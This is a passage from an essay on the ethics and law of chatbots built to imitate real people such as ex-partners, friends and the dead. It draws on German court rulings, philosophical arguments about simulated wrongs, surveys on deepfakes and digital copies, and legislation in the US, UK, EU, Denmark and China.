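Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Order of the First Senate of 13 June 2007* (2007), upheld a ban on a novel because of how it portrayed the author's former girlfriend, but found that its portrayal of her mother did not justify a ban. The court presumed that a novel is fiction, even when readers can recognise the people behind it, and held that people have no right to refuse to be the model for a character. But the more closely a character resembles the original, the more seriously the novel affects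 that person. If it touches on the most protected parts of someone's life, the author must fictionalise more.

The novel portrayed the mother as a mentally ill alcoholic who bullied her family, and showed her daughter having sex with the narrator and considering an abortion. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the ban for the daughter but not for the mother. Three of the eight justices wrote dissenting opinions, according to the court's *Decisions published in the Official Digest (BVerfGE)*.

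If the woman published her persona skill, it would compare poorly with a novel by this standard. A novelist can make a character less like the real person, but bot makers usually correct their bots to be more like that person. Each time she tells the bot that "he would not say that", it becomes harder to call it an invented character. Labelling the bot as fiction would not be enough, because the court said that a report falsely labelled as a novel would not receive a novel's protection.

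A nickname might not hide the boyfriend, because his friends could put the other details together. The court thought that recognition by people close to someone can be especially harmful, so a person does not need to be famous to have a complaint. The contrast between mother and daughter also suggests that a bot may wrong an ex more by revealing true intimacies to strangers than by making him look unpleasant.

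All of this concerns publication. In *Esra*, the court judged the seriousness of the violation by how far readers could connect the novel's content with a real person, and by how that connection would affect the person. The only reader of the undiscovered bot is the woman, who already knows what happened between them. Her bot is closer to an unpublished manuscript, and the boyfriend would have no objection to that under the reasoning in *Esra*.

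In December 2007, the court decided the "Ehrensache" case, about the portrayal of a girl who had died. According to IRIS, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found that the sexual content did not violate her rights. Under the *Esra* criteria, it could have done so only if it raised the obvious question of whether the scenes reported real events. The court also denied her the extra protection that minors receive, because that protection exists to let a young person's personality continue to develop.

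That last point would leave a murdered teenager with less protection from a public bot than a living classmate has. The parents described earlier would be unlikely to accept this. They were not objecting that a bot would interfere with their children's development, so the court's reason does not address their complaint.

### Role-play without a partner

When people act out a scene together, each can agree to it, set limits and stop. Mulert argues that this can redeem a simulation that would otherwise be wrong, and that a person alone with a machine has nothing equivalent. She concludes that a couple who act out a rape by agreement may be doing nothing wrong, but that using a robot designed to simulate rape is always wrong. She draws this distinction even though everyone capable of consenting has consented in both cases, since the robot is only an object.

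Mulert starts from the view of Tillson, another writer on the ethics of simulation, that simulating a wrong disrespects the real people who suffer it and is therefore wrong unless other considerations outweigh this. She adds that the setting can sometimes cancel the disrespect. If a couple acting out a rape agree on limits beforehand and either can end the scene with a safe word, their conduct affirms the sexual autonomy that rape violates. A man who acts out a rape with a robot has no partner whose autonomy he could respect. Programming the robot to negotiate first would not help, since he would only be simulating respect.

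Mulert argues that simulated disrespect counts as real disrespect even though simulated respect does not count as real respect. She says people can express disrespect alone, but can show genuine respect only in a relationship with someone who can make claims on them. In her example, someone who burns an LGBTQ+ flag alone at home disrespects a group of people, while someone who raises one there may express solidarity but does not show respect in the same sense.

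This reply is open to doubt. A person who quietly tends a stranger's grave seems to show respect, even though the stranger can no longer claim anything. Perhaps a woman can also show respect for her ex by keeping his confidences out of her bot and deleting it once she has said goodbye. Mulert could answer that this is a different kind of respect, but it might still count in the woman's favour.

The argument is about simulated wrongdoing, so it doesn't apply to most affectionate bots. A bot that says good night or apologises for leaving does not simulate a wrong, so a human partner would have nothing to redeem. The argument does apply to a bot that begs while its maker abuses it, or to a bot modelled on a teaching assistant, which students insult. An abuser who made a bot of his former partner to act out the abuse again would be a particularly clear case.

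Another of Mulert's examples is closer to imitation bots. A couple act out a rape by agreement, but the woman pretends to be a real victim whose case was in the news. Mulert considers this wrong because the couple's agreement affirms their own autonomy but not the absent victim's. If the woman who wants her ex to beg asked a friend to play him, the friend could refuse or tell her to stop, which is a practical advantage over a bot. But on Mulert's reasoning, the friend's consent would not make the scene acceptable, because it would not be the ex's.

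The woman could say that she enjoys the begging only as a story and would never want it to happen. The philosopher Garry Young draws a similar distinction between enjoying a simulation for itself and enjoying it as a substitute for the real thing. Mulert accepts that enjoying it as a substitute seems worse, but says enjoying it for itself is still disrespectful. The woman's excuse is also less convincing when the character is her ex, since she could have invented a character to do the begging.

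If a person can express disrespect while alone, a daydream about humiliating an ex may be disrespectful too. Someone who accepts this can resolve the dilemma about a cruel bot by condemning both the bot and the daydream. They can still think the bot is worse, perhaps because it takes more deliberate effort and keeps responding for as long as the user continues. But this gives them no reason to condemn the goodbye bot, since the matching daydream is harmless.

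Mulert's argument applies less clearly to simulated affection that the real person has refused. Suppose a stalker makes a private bot of a woman who moved house to escape him, and it greets him lovingly every night. Within the fiction, she is glad to see him, so the bot does not obviously simulate a wrong. Yet many people would find it more disturbing than a bot that told him to leave her alone, because it portrays her as agreeing to something she has refused. The bot would be wrong under Lancaster's argument if he used it for sex, but a loving greeting need not be sexual. The same worry applies, though much less strongly, to a bot of an ex who has asked for no further contact.

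## What do people say when they are asked about being copied?

Öhman guessed, without data, that most people would condemn the maker of a hidden pornographic deepfake. Other arguments about the woman's bot also rely on claims about what most people would think or want, and surveys can check some of these claims.

A brief search found no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asked people about chatbots that an ex, a friend or a relative had made of them. Polls on AI romance deal with the user's current partner rather than the person copied. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots* reports one in which 61 per cent of adults said that sexting or forming a romantic connection with a chatbot is cheating. Many of them would presumably disagree with the marriage consultant who did not count a digital ex as cheating.

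The closest evidence comes from surveys about fake videos and about digital copies of the dead, and from small studies in which people imagined or built clones of themselves.

### Fake videos that the person does not know about

In *Violation of my body* (2024), Brigham and other researchers asked 315 people in the United States to imagine that someone had made a deepfake video of them without their knowledge or consent. In some scenarios the video showed them in a sexual act, and in others it showed something else, such as them saying something.

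Respondents strongly opposed making such videos and opposed sharing them even more.

This supports Öhman's guess, with two reservations. Someone who is unaware of a video could still find out about it later, and some respondents may have objected because they pictured it leaking. Opposition was also stronger when the video showed a sexual act, so people might object less to a goodbye bot than to a sexual bot.

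Some respondents were more accepting of people who seek out such videos than of people who make them. Perhaps they blamed whoever made the video, or imagined someone looking out of curiosity. If they judged bots the same way, they would be more lenient towards a stranger who opens a public bot of a murdered girl than towards its maker. This leniency would not extend to the woman with the bot of her ex, because she made the bot as well as using it.

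People outside the United States also oppose sexual deepfakes. Henry, Beard and Berryessa (2024) surveyed over 16,000 people for *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries*. Respondents, especially women, generally considered such images harmful. In the survey, 2.2 per cent said that someone had done this to them, a figure that excludes anyone who never found out, and 1.8 per cent admitted having done something similar.

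Neither survey shows whether people think an undiscovered fake harms its subject. Respondents who call images harmful may be thinking of the ones that spread. Someone who calls a secret video unacceptable may think it harms the subject, violates the subject's rights, or is disgusting. A clearer survey would specify that the subject never finds out, check that respondents believe this, and ask separately whether the fake made the subject's life worse and whether its maker wronged the subject. The check is needed because Partridge doubted that people can fully imagine a wrong with no effects.

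### A copy of a dead friend

In August 2023, 222 American adults read a story about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends consider having a company recreate her as a "virtual android", with her appearance and way of thinking, from the texts, recordings and pictures she left behind. They do not know what she would have thought of this.

The respondents rated how acceptable it would be for the friends to go ahead, first with no information about Catherine's wishes and then assuming her parents had agreed. They also said whether they would agree if they were Catherine or one of her parents. Finally, about half, chosen at random, learned that Catherine had agreed to such a copy while alive, and the rest learned that she had refused. They answered every question on a five-point scale. The table combines the answers into three groups and shows the percentage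 in each.

| Situation | Unacceptable, or would disagree | Neutral | Acceptable, or would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes are unknown | 76.6 | 12.2 | 11.3 |
| Her wishes are unknown, but her parents agree | 56.8 | 16.2 | 27.0 |
| Catherine had refused | 88.9 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Catherine had agreed | 25.4 | 16.7 | 57.9 |
| The respondent imagines being Catherine | 58.6 | 13.5 | 27.9 |
| The respondent imagines being her parent | 66.2 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

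Respondents who learned that Catherine had agreed to be copied rated the copy about two points higher on the five-point scale than those who learned that she had refused. The effect was largest among people who had called the copy unacceptable at first, so many of them seem to have objected mainly to the missing consent. But a quarter of respondents still found the copy unacceptable after learning that she had agreed. Nobody asked them why, but they may have thought it demeaning to her or bad for her friends.

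The most useful comparison for bots of exes is between refusal and silence. When Catherine had refused, 89 per cent of respondents called the copy unacceptable, and 77 per cent still did when nobody knew her wishes. Most of them apparently took silence to mean no. Lancaster's argument depends on the same assumption if it is to cover people who were never asked.

The comparison is rough. The average rating before anyone learned Catherine's wishes was 1.8 out of 5, which left little room for it to fall. The first question also included a reminder to consider "major concerns such as ethics and privacy", which the final question omitted. This change in wording may explain some of the rise in ratings among those who learned that she had agreed. It cannot explain the gap between the two halves of the sample, because both answered the same final question.

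The parents' agreement more than doubled the share of respondents who found the copy acceptable, though most still rejected it. This fits the idea that parents have the right to stop a copy of their child but not to authorise one. However, the respondents were judging what Catherine's friends did, not what her parents had a right to decide.

Respondents who used AI often and felt they understood it were slightly more accepting, while religion made almost no difference. Attitudes may therefore have softened since 2023 as more people have started using chatbots, though they may also have hardened as people have heard more about what chatbots do.

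### Would the person have agreed?

Someone who made a chatbot of her ex without asking might say that her ex would not have minded. She would be presuming consent, which means acting without asking on the grounds that the person would have said yes. Surveys can help test this claim because it is about what people want.

Catherine's friends had about as sympathetic a reason for making a copy as anyone could have, yet 59 per cent of respondents would not have wanted to be copied in her place, and only 28 per cent would have agreed. On these figures, someone who assumes that a friend would say yes will usually be wrong, and an ex with a less sympathetic reason is unlikely to have better odds. The woman does know her boyfriend, and if he had once made a bot of himself and shared it at a party, that would be better evidence of his wishes than the answers of 222 strangers. But she could also have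 asked him, whereas doctors who presume an unconscious patient's consent cannot wait for an answer.

It would also be a mistake to assume that someone else wouldn't mind being copied because you wouldn't. While 28 per cent of respondents would have agreed to a copy of themselves, only 11 per cent thought it acceptable to copy Catherine without knowing her wishes. So at least one respondent in six would have agreed to be copied but did not accept copying someone who had not been able to answer.

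The same figures help in choosing a rule for people who leave no instructions. An opt-in rule forbids copying anyone who has not agreed, while an opt-out rule allows copying anyone who has not objected. If 100 people felt as the respondents did, 28 would agree, 59 would object and 13 would be neutral. If half of those with a view never recorded it, opt-in would prevent copies of 14 people who would have agreed, and opt-out would permit copies of about 30 who would have objected.

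An economic model makes the comparison more general. Let *b* be what being copied is worth to a person, which is negative if they would rather not be, and let *b*<sub>f</sub> be what the copy is worth to people close to them. Recording a wish costs *e* in effort, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people for whom *b* is at most *x*. The advantage of opt-in over opt-out is then

Δ*W* = *e*[*F*(−*e*) − (1 − *F*(*e*))] − ∫<sub>−*e*</sub><sup>*e*</sup> (*b* + *b*<sub>f</sub>) d*F*(*b*)

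The first term compares the effort that the two rules require. Objectors have to record a choice under opt-out, and people who want a copy have to record one under opt-in, so opt-in saves effort if there are more objectors. The integral covers people who don't care enough either way to record a choice, so others may copy them only under opt-out.

For the dead, this probably favours opt-in, because there are more objectors and friends who love someone are unlikely to take much comfort in a copy she would have hated. But an ex might enjoy making the bot beg because the person copied would hate it. In that case *b*<sub>f</sub> is high where *b* is low, and with enough such makers the sum could favour opt-out, though few people would accept that as a reason to allow it. Using the model also requires a value of *b* for a copy that the person never hears of. A hedonist would set it at zero and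 someone who believes in unfelt harm would make it negative, so the model does not resolve their disagreement.

The earlier calculation about 1,000 private bots was based on the assumption that 60 per cent of exes suffer a small unfelt harm. That happens to be close to the 59 per cent here who would refuse, but the two numbers measure different things. The 59 per cent are people who objected once somebody had described the technology to them. On a desire theory, the harm depends on whether people already had a wish about it and how much they cared, which the survey didn't measure.

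### Fears about clones

The Conversation's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks* describes a University of British Columbia study in which Lee and colleagues presented 20 people with eight speculative scenarios about AI clones. Participants had three main fears. The first, which the researchers call "doppelgänger-phobia", was that a clone, or someone misusing it, would exploit or displace their identity. The second was that being copied would make them feel less unique and disturb their sense of who they are. The third was about "living memories", meaning clones of people the user knows. A clone might misrepresent the person, or the user might become too attached to it.

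Some of these fears apply less when the person copied doesn't know about the bot. A copy the boyfriend has never heard of cannot harm his sense of himself, and nobody is using it to take his place in the world. But the bot can still misrepresent him to the woman. After two months of evenings with it, she may remember him as readier to apologise than he was. The participants who worried about attachment were also thinking of themselves as possible users, so the same person could dread being copied and be tempted to copy someone else.

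A study of twenty people can show what kinds of worry exist, but not how common each one is. Scenarios about an uncanny new technology may also make people fearful.

Huang, Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Mirror to Companion*, used a story-completion exercise to explore what 20 people saw as the values and risks of creating chatbot clones of themselves. In *Creating text-based AI clones of myself*, 12 participants spent seven days building text-based clones and talking to them, and each adapted the clone to their own circumstances. So some people are willing to have a chatbot imitate them when they control it, which fits the consent-based criterion. But volunteers for a cloning study are probably more comfortable with the idea than most people.

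### From videos and androids to text

The boyfriend's bot has no face or body, so people might mind it less than the copies in the surveys. A stranger who sees a realistic video may believe that it records something that happened. A chat log in which a bot apologises is much weaker evidence that the man apologised. Sexual videos also show a body, which many people regard as especially private.

But people might mind text bots more than fake videos. Someone can make a deepfake from a holiday photo, whereas a persona skill may contain four years of private messages, including what the boyfriend said about his sister. A person who would laugh at a fake video of himself dancing might be furious about a bot that contains those messages. The bot also keeps answering for as long as the woman writes to it. People answering a survey about videos have no reason to consider either difference.

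Catherine's copy was closer to a chatbot because it used her texts and imitated how she thought. But it also looked like her, a company would have made it, and several friends would have known about it. Respondents who disliked the android might have accepted a private chatbot, or they might have found it worse for one person to use her messages in secret.

The wording of a question is likely to matter more when the subject is so unfamiliar. One questionnaire could describe a bot as "writing practice messages to an ex with an AI", and another could describe the same bot as "a clone of your ex trained on their private messages". Both descriptions would be accurate, but they would probably get very different answers. A good experiment would randomly vary whether the copy is text or video, whether the maker used real messages, whether anyone else can open it and what it is for. Until researchers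 run an experiment like this, it is uncertain whether applying the findings about videos to text would overstate or understate people's objections.

### What a majority can show

Survey answers matter more to some of the objections than to others. Under contextual integrity, whether uploading someone's messages is a breach depends partly on the norms under which they wrote them, and surveys are evidence of those norms. On the harm-based criterion, surveys help predict how upset people would be if they found out they had been copied. On the consent-based criterion, surveys show that makers should not assume consent.

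Survey answers cannot show that the ex is entitled to refuse. Many people would probably also refuse to let a former partner gossip about them, but that would not give them a veto. Even if 59 per cent of people say they would not agree to a copy, someone still has to argue that the decision belongs to them. And if the woman uses the bot cruelly, she cannot defend this by saying that the ex is in the minority who would have agreed to be copied, because his consent would not have covered cruelty.

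## What does the law forbid?

Whether the ex-boyfriend has a legal right to refuse depends on the country, on who can open the bot, and on whether it has a face or a voice. The simplest case is the woman's own bot, which she made from four years of his messages. It only writes text, he is alive, and nobody else can open it. As of December 2026, she has probably broken no American law by making it. In Europe and China, the company that runs the model faces more legal risk than she does.

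### The private bot in American law

The United States has no general rule against imitating someone, so the ex would have to rely on older claims. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, lists four invasions of privacy. One is intruding on someone's private affairs in a highly offensive way. The woman did not intrude, because he sent her the messages himself, but breaking into his account to get them would have been intrusion. Two others, disclosing private facts and placing someone in a false light, require publicity, which means telling the public or so many people that the matter is bound to become public. Typing his messages into a chatbot does not meet that requirement.

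The fourth is appropriation, the use of someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit. It fits the bot best because the Restatement does not require a commercial benefit, and comfort might count as a benefit. But the typical defendant has put a stranger's face in an advertisement or posed as someone else to a third party, and some states limit the claim to commercial uses. A judge would probably hesitate to extend it to a bot labeled with a nickname and kept in a private folder.

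Defamation requires a false statement of fact to reach at least one person other than its subject. The company's model generated the statement and the woman read it, so the ex might argue that the company defamed him to her. The radio host Mark Walters made a similar claim in *Walters v. OpenAI*, after ChatGPT gave a journalist the false information that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and Walters had suffered no damage. The ex would have a stronger case if the woman believed the bot's statement, but he would still have to show that the company was at fault.

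The right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, comes mostly from state law. California's statute covers the knowing use of someone's name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising, and New York's covers advertising and trade. The woman sells nothing, and although the company earns money from her conversations, it may not know that the character with the nickname imitates a real man.

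A less obvious possibility is that the bot infringes copyright. The writer of a letter normally owns the copyright in its text even though the recipient owns the paper, and the same should hold for messages. Copying four years of his messages into a bot therefore uses his work without permission. But many messages are too short to qualify for copyright, and the woman could argue that private copying for this purpose is fair use. Copyright protects only his wording, so it would not cover a bot that copies his habit of dodging questions.

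### What changes when others can open it

If the woman published the bot, several of these claims would become realistic. A bot that told strangers about his sister's medication would disclose private facts, and the sister could sue too. False statements about him could be defamatory if readers took them as factual. Labeling the bot's replies as fiction would help the woman against a defamation claim, but the information about the medication would still be private.

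Someone who makes a chatbot with hostile intent can also commit a crime. The federal cyberstalking law under which James Florence pleaded guilty requires a course of conduct and an intention such as harassing or intimidating the victim. The conduct must also put the victim in reasonable fear of serious injury, or cause or be reasonably likely to cause substantial emotional distress. Prosecutors could use this law without a new one because its definition does not depend on chatbots. Because it requires intent, it does not cover someone who publishes a bot of an ex out of affection and never means to trouble him.

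The ex might prefer to sue the platform, which has more money. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protects a platform against most claims over a profile that a user wrote, but it may not cover the model's replies. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it, and a company whose model composes a sentence seems at least partly responsible for that sentence.

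The company could answer that the user chose the person, supplied the facts and typed the prompt, while the model merely rearranged the facts. That argument is more convincing when a bot repeats a professor's address that a stalker typed into her profile than when the model invents a crime she never committed. Closure would be in a weak position because it instructed its personas to apologise before any user had said anything. American courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to text like this.

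Section 230 also does not limit intellectual property law, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that includes state rights of publicity. The Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that this exception covers only federal intellectual property law, while the Third Circuit held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it can also cover state publicity rights. A woman whose photo appears on a commercial chatbot without her consent may therefore have a claim against the platform in Pennsylvania but not in California.

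### Voices, faces and sexual images

Most new laws and bills on digital imitation deal with how people look and sound. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice and likeness, and can make a company liable for offering a tool whose main purpose is to produce them without permission. A chatbot that only writes in someone's style produces neither, so the act would become relevant only if the chatbot added a cloned voice.

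The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a similar right in federal law. Donaldson (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that it would give everyone an intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness, and make people and companies liable for producing or distributing one without authorisation. Taken literally, "producing" would include making a voice bot and keeping it private, but the version introduced in 2025 attached liability to making a replica available to the public. The bill is not law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), and nobody has reported a vote by the full Senate since.

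The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish certain intimate images, including deepfakes, without the subject's consent. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, according to UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill*. For a deepfake of an adult, a conviction also requires that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The law covers only published images, so it does not apply to a public bot that writes explicit messages in a woman's name or to a picture that its maker never publishes.

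Another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let people sue over sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but UA.News reported in November that the House had not voted on it. The bill would cover those who create or commission such images as well as those who distribute them, so it could affect companion apps that generate nude pictures of a user's colleague.

In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult who does not consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that the adult consents. The offence has been in force since February 2026. Prosecutors need not show that the maker shared the image, meant to harm anyone or caused distress. This law comes closer than any other discussed here to the view that a secret fake can wrong someone who never finds out, and it closely resembles Lancaster's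 argument about sex robots. But the offence does not cover an app that only exchanges sexual text with its user, however exactly it imitates a real person, because the app creates no image.

Parliament has since gone further against the makers of such tools. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes new offences in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 aimed at AI generators of intimate images, and a duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours.

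### Denmark's bill

Danish politicians have proposed a broader right that would not depend on sexual content. IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* describes Bill L 49, which Culture Minister Zenia Stampe introduced on 8 October 2026. It would generally prohibit publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of an identifiable person's appearance, voice or movements without that person's consent. Whoever shared the imitation would have to show that the person had consented. The person imitated could seek compensation and a court order for its removal, but whoever shared it would not face criminal penalties.

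The Danish bill has often been mistaken for a law, partly because its start date has moved. The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025) gave a start date of 31 March 2026. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, expected the bill to take effect in July. The government now proposes 1 January 2027. Parliament sent the bill to committee after a first reading on 22 October, and it was still pending in November, according to RTV Slon's Bosnian report *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana*.

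Even if the bill passes, it would not protect the boyfriend from a text bot. According to RTV Slon, the protected characteristics are physical, which would exclude his habit of answering "depends" without a full stop. Nor would the bill cover private imitations. It would cover a case like a published bot with his cloned voice, unless the maker could rely on the exception for satire and parody.

Critics have questioned putting the right in copyright law. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) notes that European countries have traditionally protected voice and image as personality rights, which people cannot transfer and use mainly to defend themselves against misuse. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) argue that copyright serves economic and cultural purposes and is the wrong framework for personal identity. The choice may make little difference to someone whose ex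 has published a bot that imitates their voice, since either kind of right could get it removed. It matters more for people who might sign their likeness away. A right modelled on property suits the consent-based criterion. If some uses of a person are degrading even with permission, a right that nobody can sell fits better.

### Personal data in Europe

Data protection law does cover text. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the boyfriend's messages and false statements about him are personal data if someone can identify him from them. But the regulation does not apply to a person acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", which seems to include keeping a bot of an ex on one's own computer for comfort.

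The exemption ends when the bot becomes public. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had written about her colleagues on a web page, including one's injured foot. The EU's Court of Justice held that publishing data to an indefinite number of people is not a household activity. If the woman published her persona skill, she would need a legal ground for processing his data, such as his consent. Journalism and literature have their own exemptions, so she might call the bot a work of fiction, but the *Esra* decision suggests that the label alone would not be enough.

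The exemption doesn't cover the company either. According to a recital to the GDPR, the regulation still applies to businesses that provide the means for household processing. If the woman uploads the messages, the company needs its own legal grounds for using them, and the conditions are stricter for health data such as the sister's medication. In principle, the company must also inform people whose data it has obtained from someone else, usually within a month. The regulation waives this duty when informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the company has only a nickname for the ex and no address. Without that exception, the company would have to tell the ex, and bots on commercial platforms would not go undiscovered.

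The ex may ask any company whether it holds his data, but he would have to guess which one to ask, and the company would have to identify him from a chat with somebody called "bean". If he succeeded, he could demand that the company erase the data. Compensation is harder to get. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a person can claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR only if it caused them damage, though the damage need not be serious. A regulator can fine the company without proof that he was harmed.

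The United Kingdom kept these rules largely intact after leaving the EU. English law also has an older claim, breach of confidence, which applies when someone who received information in confidence uses it without authorisation. In 1964, a court used it to stop the Duke of Argyll from revealing what his former wife had told him during their marriage. The woman who uploads her ex's secrets arguably breaches his confidence too. She doesn't have to make the secrets public for the claim to apply, so in theory he could bring it before anyone else learns them. Judges have left open whether he would have to show some detriment.

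Outside Europe, the boyfriend may have no say over what happens to the data. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, warns that someone could buy or license the conversations held by Character.ai after its bankruptcy filing. American bankruptcy law provides for an independent privacy review when a bankrupt company wants to sell customers' personal information in violation of its own privacy policy. But the law defines that information as what customers provide about themselves, so it does not cover what the woman wrote about her boyfriend.

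### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

The regulator Ofcom stated in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) that a site where users create chatbots and share them with others is a "user-to-user service" under the Online Safety Act 2023. What those bots write counts as user-generated content, just as if a person had written it. Ofcom wrote the letter partly in response to bots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, and specifically mentioned tools for making bots that mimic real people. In American law, by contrast, it matters a great deal whether the user or the company's model wrote the words.

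Under the Act, the platform must assess the risk of illegal content and of content harmful to children, reduce those risks, and provide an easy way to report such material. But imitating someone does not in itself make content illegal, so a chatbot that uses a dead girl's name and politely helps with homework might comply even if her parents hated it.

The Act may not cover a bot that only its maker can talk to. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not apply to a chatbot that lets people interact only with it and not with each other, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. The woman's bot probably meets all three conditions.

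Ministers want to narrow this gap. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) proposed a power to bring unregulated AI services under the Act by regulation, with duties to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit serious offences. The bill containing the proposal became the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April 2026. In late November, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* still described stronger regulation of chatbots as a government plan. Even the wider rules would address only illegal content and crime, so they would not cover a user's kind goodbye to a chatbot that imitates an ex without the ex's consent.

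### The ex-partner bots in China

A lawyer's warning to Zhang about using an ex's chat records may be too broad when the bot is private. China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires consent or another legal ground, but it exempts individuals who handle information for personal or family affairs, much as European law does. A man who trains a bot of his ex-girlfriend for his own use can invoke this exemption. Someone who charges to install the bot is running a business, and could hardly invoke it if they handle her messages in the process.

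The Chinese Civil Code may give the ex more protection. It forbids making, using or publishing a person's portrait without consent, with some exceptions, and protects voices in a similar way. A private bot with a generated picture of the ex could therefore break the rule even if the picture is never published. The code also forbids processing someone's private information without express consent, and recognises further personal rights based on freedom and dignity.

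The Beijing Internet Court has applied these rights to imitation bots. An app let users create an "AI companion", choose its name, picture and relationship to them, and teach it how to reply. Many users chose the same public figure, who had not agreed to this and sued. The court held that the company had infringed his rights to his name and portrait and his general personality rights, because the companion copied his image as a whole and affected his dignity and freedom. It rejected the company's defence that users had uploaded the material, since the company had designed the product around such companions. China's Supreme People's Court publicised the case in 2022 as a model for other courts. The ruling concerned a celebrity and a commercial app with many users, so it does not show that one woman's offline bot would be unlawful, although the court's reasoning about dignity does not obviously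 depend on fame.

China has also regulated companion services directly. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, China Daily, 2026) reports that the interim measures apply to services offered to the public in China that simulate human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction. The measures took effect on 15 July 2026. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) lists their aims, including protecting national security, the public interest and the legitimate rights of individuals. A company that hosts bots that imitate people's exes would have to follow the measures. A programmer who runs a free persona skill at home offers nothing to the public, and it is less clear how the measures apply to the developer who posted the skill.

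### If the person is dead

Most of the boyfriend's legal claims would end when he died. In the United States, defamation law does not cover the dead, and privacy claims other than appropriation generally belong only to the living. The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, though member states may make their own rules, and France lets people leave instructions for how their data should be handled after they die.

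In some American states, the right of publicity continues after death. In Texas, where Jennifer Crecente died, it lasts for 50 years and passes to heirs if the person's name or likeness had commercial value at death or acquired it later. To stop others from using his murdered daughter's name, Drew Crecente might have to argue that it was worth money, even though his complaint was that a company was trying to profit from her. He could also sue for his own distress, but he would have to show that somebody had behaved outrageously and had either intended to cause him severe distress or recklessly disregarded the risk of it.

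The Danish bill would protect people for 50 years after death, without any test of commercial value. It would probably not have covered the Crecente bot, which combined text with a real school photo. It would more likely cover a bot that offered calls in Sewell Setzer's voice.

Under Chinese law, close relatives may ask to see, correct or delete a dead person's data for the relatives' own legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise. A spouse, child or parent can also bring a claim over the dead person's name, portrait, reputation or privacy.

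German law relies on dignity. In its 1971 *Mephisto* decision, about a novel based on a dead actor, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state's duty to protect human dignity continues after death. The protection is narrower than a living person's and fades with time. It would probably do more to help a parent who objects to a bot that sexually degrades their murdered daughter than a parent who objects to a bot that imitates her to help with homework. This is close to Levenbook's view of degradation.

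### What anyone could enforce

A bot can be unlawful and still escape legal action because the people affected don't know about it. If the woman uploads the sister's medical history, the company may immediately be in breach of the GDPR, but neither the sister nor her brother can complain until they find out. If he finds out years later, he may have missed the deadline for suing, although some courts count from the day a person could reasonably have discovered the wrong.

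Public authorities can act without waiting for him. A data protection regulator can inspect a company's records, Ofcom can investigate a platform, and the police can find a fake intimate image while searching a computer for something else. Federal agents found the professor's likeness on Florence's Snapchat account in that way. But a regulator examining a companion company would probably look at its systems as a whole, and might never discover which characters imitate real exes. An offline bot would be found only through a search of the woman's own devices, and the police would have no grounds to search them for a text bot that is legal to keep.

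In the table, "undiscovered bot" means the woman's private, text-only bot of her living ex, unless the entry concerns the dead.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main basis | Does it apply to the undiscovered bot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US privacy torts | In force | Dignity and harm; consent is a defence | Probably not; appropriation is the closest fit |
| US defamation law | In force | Harm to reputation | Not to the maker; a claim against the company is unlikely to succeed |
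| US state publicity and likeness laws | In force | Consent, mostly for commercial use | No |
| US cyberstalking law | In force | Harm and hostile intent | No |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | In force | Consent, plus harm or intent for adult deepfakes | No; published intimate images only |
| NO FAKES Act (US) | Bill | Consent | No; voice and visual likeness only |
| DEFIANCE Act (US) | Bill | Consent | No; sexual images only |
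| Offence of creating intimate images (England and Wales) | In force | Consent | Not to text, but it does apply to a secret sexual image |
| Breach of confidence (England and Wales) | In force | Consent to the use of confidences | Possibly, if she uploads his secrets |
| GDPR and its UK version | In force | Consent or another legal ground | Not to the maker; yes to a company that holds identifiable messages |
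| Online Safety Act (UK) | In force; extension planned | Harm | Probably not |
| Bill L 49 (Denmark) | Bill | Consent | No; public imitations of physical traits only |
| Personal Information Protection Law (China) | In force | Consent or another legal ground | Probably not to the maker; it can apply to a company |
| Civil Code (China) | In force | Consent and dignity | Uncertain for text; more likely with a picture or voice |
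| Rules on human-like AI services (China) | In force since 15 July | Mainly harm | Not to the maker; yes to a company offering the service |
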